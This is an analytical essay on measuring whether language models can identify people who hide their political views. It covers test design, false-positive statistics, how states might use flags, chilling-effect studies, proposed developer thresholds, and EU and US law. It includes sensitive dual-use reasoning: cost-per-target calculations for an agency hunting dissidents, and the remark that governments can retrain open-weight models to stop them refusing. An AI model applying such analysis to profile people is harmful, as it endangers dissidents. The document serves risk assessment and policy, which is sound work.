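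Even these numbers are enough only if the model raises no false alarms. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% would flag at least one of the 3,000 non-targets about 78% of the time, and a single false alarm raises the upper limit on the rate to 0.16%. Estimating the rate takes more people than showing that it is below a given limit. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 30,000 non-targets should produce about 30 false alarms, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.14%.

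The researchers must also choose the prompt and cut-off before the test, using a separate group of people. If they try many combinations on the same 3,000 people they use for the test, one may well make no errors by luck.

When matches are rare, a test needs many accounts without a match to estimate precision reliably. Lermen and colleagues report that their method would find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but they tested it on only about 5,000 accounts without one. A single false alarm among those would be a rate of 0.02%, which would limit precision to about a third even if the method found every match. The reported precision therefore requires a cut-off with no false alarms, and zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, a method that found 9% of matches would have a precision of about 1.5%. The researchers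 acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

Sensitivity depends on the number of targets. To measure a proportion *S* to within *L* in either direction with 95% confidence, a test needs about

1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *L*²

targets. For a sensitivity near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 96, so 100 targets would be enough. A formula in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* divides this number by the base rate to find how many people to recruit if they come from the general population. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 96 organisers would take 96,000 participants. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, gives a medical example. Measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within 2.5 points takes 26,580 people if 5% of them have the disease, because only 1,329 of the participants would be patients.

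Recruiting targets separately is therefore much cheaper, but it gives the model a new shortcut. If the organisers come from trade unions and everyone else comes from an online survey panel, a model could tell the groups apart by spotting union members. For each organiser, the researchers should include several people from the same union or neighbourhood who did not organise anything.

A margin of ten points is also too wide when sensitivity is low, as it probably will be at a strict cut-off. If the model finds 8 of 100 targets, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%. With a base rate and false positive rate of 0.1% each, precision could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 700 targets.

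The next table shows the most that existing collections could establish, assuming that everyone in each collection was a non-target and that the model flagged none of them.

| Collection | People | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, chatbot users | 38 | 7.6% |
| SynthPAI, invented profiles | 300 | 1.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Facebook ads | 891 | 0.34% |
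| Alizadeh and colleagues, X users | 1,384 | 0.22% |
| Lee and colleagues, Reddit | 1,992 | 0.15% |
| Lee and colleagues, Debate.org | 3,511 | 0.09% |
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, Twitter | 3,938 | 0.08% |

Only the last two have limits below 0.1%, and neither is close to 0.01%. If the test treated Republicans as the targets, Debate.org would have only 1,735 non-targets and a limit of 0.17%. Larger collections exist, such as the roughly 574,000 Reddit labels that Alkiek and colleagues used, but those labels come from what people displayed or did in public. None of these studies identified people who were hiding their views.

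Every country and language in the test needs its own 3,000 non-targets, because a low false positive rate in English doesn't guarantee one in Mandarin. Five countries would need 15,000, a large study but one a survey company could run. Analysts' time is a tighter constraint. At ten minutes per person, reading 3,000 people's posts takes 500 hours, and the analysts using the model would have to read them too. A practical compromise is to compare analysts with and without the model at a false positive rate of 1%, which needs only about 300 non-targets, and to test only the model at stricter cut-offs.

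### Whether the test builds the tool

The most serious objection to designing such a test is that a good one would also be most of a system for identifying dissidents. It would produce a labelled set of posts by people who hide their views, a method refined to find those people, and a measured error rate, all of which a security agency could use.

The first two are manageable, because the researchers can delete the data and keep the method secret. Lermen and colleagues released neither their matching code nor their processed data, and described their agent only in general terms. They published their results because they judged that any moderately sophisticated actor could already do the same with public models, while users and platforms didn't know about the danger.

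That argument is weaker for concealed dissent, because nobody knows yet whether models can detect it. An agency that tries a chatbot today has no reliable way to learn how often it is right. If a published study showed that a particular model detects 30% of hidden organisers with few false alarms, the agency would learn that the method works and which model to use.

The more closely the test resembles a real search for dissidents, the more useful its results are to both developers and police, and no choice of participants removes that conflict. For example, using volunteers in democracies might limit what a police force could learn about its own population, but it would then also limit what a developer could learn about the danger.

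Not testing also has risks. At least one surveillance vendor has tried to build a political profiling platform without any public evidence that it works, and such a tool's mistakes could harm people even if nobody measures them. For models with published weights, testing after release is also too late.

Running the test in stages would reduce the hazard. The first stage would check the procedure on synthetic profiles, and the second would be a pilot with 100 targets and 300 non-targets in one country. If the model found almost nobody in the pilot at a false positive rate of 1%, and showed no clear gain over predictions from demographics, the researchers could stop before building a large labelled collection. The model couldn't do better at a rate of 0.1%, because sensitivity can't rise as the cut-off gets stricter.

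Someone other than the researchers should decide what to publish, before seeing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes store the plans for dangerous experiments in restricted registries and review the methods before data collection begins. This makes sense for biological weapons, which governments mostly want to keep out of other people's hands. But the institutes belong to governments, which are the likely users of surveillance. The reviewers should therefore include people from outside the state, such as digital rights groups and organisations that work with exiles, with the power to stop the study.

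The public version of the results could give each model's sensitivity in broad ranges and how much better it does than guesses based on demographics, but leave out the prompts, the cut-offs and the clues that identified people. Developers would receive the details they need to add safeguards. The omissions would make the results harder for outside scientists to check, so the reviewers would need access to everything and permission to publish their disagreements.

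## Which thresholds would matter

A good test would measure how many dissidents a model finds, how many other people it flags and what the search costs. Whether those results should cause alarm depends on how the operator uses the flags. An agency might use them to choose whom to investigate, punish everyone flagged without checking, or just let people know that it is reading their posts. An error rate too high for useful investigations might not matter to an agency that relies on fear.

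### Choosing whom to investigate

When officers check every flagged name, false alarms take up their time, so the agency needs to know how many files they must review for each target found. That number is one divided by the precision. The table uses a population of one million with 1,000 targets and a cut-off that flags 0.1% of non-targets, or 999 people. It assumes normally distributed scores, as in the earlier ranking example.

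| Correct in each group on a balanced test | Targets found | Files reviewed per target |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 299 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 579 | 2.7 |

A seemingly moderate improvement from 80% to 95% on a balanced test means finding seven times as many targets. With the 80% classifier, the average target scores well below the strict cut-off, so only unusually high-scoring targets get onto the list. With the 95% classifier, the average target scores slightly above it.

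Raising accuracy from 80% to 82% would increase the number of dissidents found from 80 to 104. A balanced test with 500 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a developer could report no significant change even if its model found nearly a third more of them. If the scores instead followed a logistic distribution, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% would increase the number found from 16 to 265.

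The agency also has to pay for a model to read everyone's posts:

cost per target = (people scanned × price of a scan + people flagged × price of a check) / targets found

Suppose a check takes two hours at $20 an hour and scanning one person costs $1, the least that Lermen and colleagues paid for an agent that searched the web. Each target would then cost about $13,100 with the 80% classifier and $1,800 with the 95% one. If a model that only read the posts cost one cent per person, those costs would fall to about $670 and $130. In this example, cheaper scanning helps the agency more than better accuracy does, and a threshold based only on accuracy wouldn't account for the cost of scanning.

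Low precision therefore limits this use mainly by taking up staff time. That limit does little to protect people who are wrongly flagged. Even with the 95% classifier, 999 of the 1,578 people under investigation would have been flagged by mistake.

### Punishing without checking

If officials dismiss or detain everyone on the list, they will punish an innocent person for every false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 9,000 for nine in ten of the people punished to be real targets. The 95% classifier could achieve this if its scores were normally distributed, but only by flagging no more than about 245 people, 221 of them targets. With logistically distributed scores, its precision could not exceed 27% at any cut-off.

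Finding out which case applies would require confirming a false positive rate of about 0.0025%. That means testing roughly 120,000 non-targets without a single false alarm, 40 times the 3,000 proposed for each country in the test. An official who claims a system is accurate enough to punish people automatically is therefore very unlikely to have evidence for that claim. Punishing people for their opinions would be wrong even if every flag were correct, and a more accurate system would do more harm to real dissidents.

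A state that tolerates false arrests, as China did in Xinjiang, doesn't need such evidence.

Some punishments also do the state almost no harm when they fall on the wrong people. Suppose that 30% of applicants for government jobs privately disapprove of the government. If a model had a likelihood ratio of 4, about 63% of the applicants it flagged would disapprove, and a ministry with plenty of other candidates might reject everyone flagged.

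### Frightening everyone

A monitoring system can silence people who believe it might identify them, even if it never identifies anyone. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested for this effect in an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some participants read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, some read an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read standard instructions. Everyone then received three sensitive questions, about protests, sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine, and a harmless one about long working hours. They could decline to answer any of the questions.

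The reminder raised the refusal rate on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31%, and had no effect on the harmless question. (The paper's main regression table lists the effect as 0.003, but the raw percentages fit 0.033.) Most of the effect came from the question of whether protests for political change are justified.

The reminder seems to have silenced critics more than supporters. The share of people who called the invasion unjustified fell by 4.2 points, while the share who called it justified rose by 0.9. Some of this difference could be chance, since Karpa's main tests compare refusals rather than particular answers. But if the difference is real, a government that frightens people will also look more popular in surveys.

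The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Those who followed foreign media were still more willing to answer overall. The assurance of privacy had no measurable effect, so a developer's promise that its model won't look for dissidents may not reassure people either.

An increase of 3.3 points is small, but it came from a short reminder in a survey, in a country where many people already refuse to answer. The reminder contained nothing about how well the government could interpret what it collected. This supports the idea that belief in surveillance is enough, although the experiment did not compare an accurate system with an inaccurate one.

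Evidence from a democracy is weaker. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article every three days for six weeks. Each time, they randomly assigned people to material that did or did not mention data surveillance. For example, one article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance version covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because of the ban. When people read about surveillance, their comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for sensitive information or answer a personal question.

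A feeling of being watched may not have caused the drop in comfort. That feeling rose by only 0.04 on its own five-point scale, about a quarter as much as comfort fell, and the paired articles covered different stories. The effect also didn't seem to build up. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 over the six weeks, and people who happened to see more articles about surveillance were not significantly less comfortable than those who saw fewer.

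Studies of real events avoid some of these problems. According to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by 20% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013, and stayed lower. But Festic and colleagues summarise a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, conducted before and after its national security law took effect, in which opponents of the government feared the law more but responded by managing their privacy more carefully and becoming more politically active.

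To scare people into silence, a state probably needs only enough accuracy for them to think the police punish critics more often than loyal citizens. Otherwise, they have less reason to keep quiet, because silence doesn't protect them. A state can meet this requirement by visibly punishing open critics, whom it can find with a keyword search instead of a model that detects hidden views.

The two aims also conflict. An agency that wants to find hidden opponents has reason to keep its system secret, because people who know about it will write more carefully. If the agency wants silence instead, that caution serves its purpose, so it has reason to advertise the system and exaggerate its accuracy. Researchers who overstate what models can infer may therefore help frighten people, even if the models work poorly.

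### Four candidate thresholds

Accuracy thresholds can help decide when a model would make it much easier to find people with particular political beliefs, though no threshold can guard against a system that works by making people afraid, whether or not its inferences are accurate. The company frameworks described earlier contain no thresholds for political inference, so the numbers below are proposals.

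| Test result | Possible threshold | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Better than analysts at equal cost | Twice as many targets found for the same money | Check who is uploading large numbers of strangers' posts, and stop political profiling |
| Works on people who conceal their views | A likelihood ratio of 100 at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Block inference of strangers' politics, and do not publish the model's weights |
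| Gain over demographics | Twice as many targets found as from age, sex, address and religion, at the same false positive rate | Warn groups at risk that avoiding political topics may no longer protect them |
| Success across countries | The likelihood ratio above, in countries with different languages and party systems | Treat the ability as a dangerous capability, with outside review before release |

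Comparing the model with analysts at equal cost accounts for falling prices and saved staff time, which comparing accuracy alone does not. However, a model can beat people at a task that neither does well, as Gemini did with Facebook ads in Chen and colleagues' test. Passing this threshold should therefore lead to closer monitoring, and stronger measures should require evidence that the model can find people.

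The likelihood ratio among people who conceal their views provides that evidence. A ratio of 100 at a false positive rate of 0.1% means the model finds a tenth of the targets. At a base rate of 0.1%, investigators would review about 11 files for each target found, which a small team could manage. If scores are normally distributed, a classifier that correctly classifies about 82% of each group on a balanced test would reach this ratio.

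GPT-4o came close to 82% on Reddit, but only with open partisans, so it may be far from the threshold for people who hide their views.

The threshold of 100 is partly arbitrary, since a large agency could work with a ratio of 20 and review about 50 files per target. It also applies only to rare targets such as organisers. A threshold for private disapproval, which may be common, would have to be much lower.

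Developers also need to decide in advance how to treat uncertain results. If a model finds 8 of 100 targets at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its likelihood ratio could plausibly be from 35 to 150, even if the false positive rate is known exactly. Acting when the upper end of that range passes 100 would be safer. It would also give developers a reason to run larger tests, because a small test could trigger restrictions on a harmless model.

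A model that predicts political beliefs no better than demographics alone can still put a whole group under false suspicion, as in the earlier example of a religious minority. If a model falls below this threshold but readily assigns people political labels based on their religion or ethnicity, the developer should prevent that and warn the groups concerned, rather than treat the result as reassuring.

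Success across several countries is stronger evidence than success in one that the ability would carry over to places where nobody can safely test it. But it should not be a condition for acting, because a model that could find hidden organisers only in Mandarin would still endanger many people. Success in one country should trigger restrictions on similar requests in that country's language, and success in several would justify treating the ability as a general danger.

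### Models that anyone can download

Most of these responses depend on the developer controlling access, which it gives up when it publishes a model's weights. A government can then retrain its copy to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall it.

A government could also improve the model by training it on labelled posts of its own. If that raised the model's balanced accuracy from 80% to 85%, the number of targets found in the worked example would nearly double, from 80 to 154. Developers who plan to publish weights should therefore test the model before and after such training, and leave a wider safety margin. If they find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, they should expect that an open model may later gain the same ability, and use the time before then to warn people at risk.

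Withholding weights harms people who want to hide what their writing reveals about them. A tool such as Shao and colleagues' AgentStealth, which rewrites text on the user's own device, needs a model that the user can download. A guess that a model might help the police is a weak reason to withhold every capable model. A measured likelihood ratio would be a better reason, particularly if no available model could match it.

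### European law

European law restricts inferring political opinions but sets no accuracy threshold. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, with exceptions that include explicit consent.

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that the rules on sensitive data also cover data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. A Lithuanian ethics commission had published officials' declarations on its website. As Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains, the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation, so publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. The case did not concern politics, but Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* lists political views among the information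 that the ruling protects.

This could make a post about a truck sensitive data if someone can infer the writer's party from it. The better models get at such inferences, the more everyday text Article 9 could cover. The court did not say how reliable an inference must be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the EU's data protection board has said that inferences about sensitive traits may themselves be special category data, so a wrong guess could count too.

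Article 9 also has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", so it may protect unstated beliefs better than stated ones. Someone who posts "I vote Green" has made their politics public, but someone who posts about a truck arguably hasn't, even if a model can infer their politics from the post.

A separate directive, rather than the GDPR, mostly governs police investigations. It bans profiling that results in discrimination based on political opinions and other sensitive traits. National security agencies largely fall outside both laws, although they may be the most likely to search for dissidents.

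The EU's AI Act goes further for biometric data, such as faces and voices, by banning AI systems that use it to infer an individual's political opinions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a prohibited system that analyses people's photos on social media to guess their political orientation and send them political messages.

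The ban does not cover text. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that sorting people by their social media activity is not biometric categorisation under the Act. So the Act bans the kind of inference Kosinski tested on faces but not the kind Lee and colleagues tested on posts, although GPT-4o was more accurate on Reddit users than the face system was on photos. The two studies tested different populations, but the ban is clearly not based on accuracy. One reason for treating faces differently is that people can choose what they post more easily than how they look.

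### United States proposals

Several US proposals would restrict how the government gets data. In the opinion column *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, Brown (2026) urges Congress to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act to close loopholes that allow warrantless searches and purchases of sensitive data. Such limits would make some profiles less complete, but an agency can read public posts without a warrant or a purchase.

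*Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead proposes a limit on analysis: Congress would bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. The group argues that such surveillance threatens people on both left and right, and cites a US Postal Service programme that tracked posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G.

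This would restrict mass searches without anyone having to measure a model's accuracy. The restriction's scope would depend largely on how Congress defined sentiment analysis, which usually means sorting text into positive, negative and neutral. A tool that inferred party affiliation from posts about cars might fall outside the definition.

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, comes closest to explicitly banning political profiling. It would stop the Department of Defense from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". It would also bar the department from using AI solely to monitor or profile activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.

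The bill would cover the NSA, which belongs to the Department of Defense, but not the State Department or Homeland Security, whose officials were involved in the visa disputes. The word "solely" could also let an agency claim a second purpose. Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that she expected the bill to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include such limits. Presidential policy has moved the other way. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a new memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a directive centred on civil rights and privacy.

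The bill sets an accuracy threshold only for weapons. The Secretary of Defense could waive its limits on autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators doing the same job. The same rule for surveillance would permit the models that are best at finding dissidents, so models that are better than human analysts at political profiling should face more restrictions.

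People who sue over surveillance face a further obstacle in US courts. The Cato Institute criticises two Supreme Court decisions, *Laird* and *Clapper*, for treating chilling effects as speculative. The fall in Wikipedia traffic and the Kazakh experiment suggest that these effects are real and measurable. But both findings are averages over many people, and a plaintiff usually has to show a personal injury.
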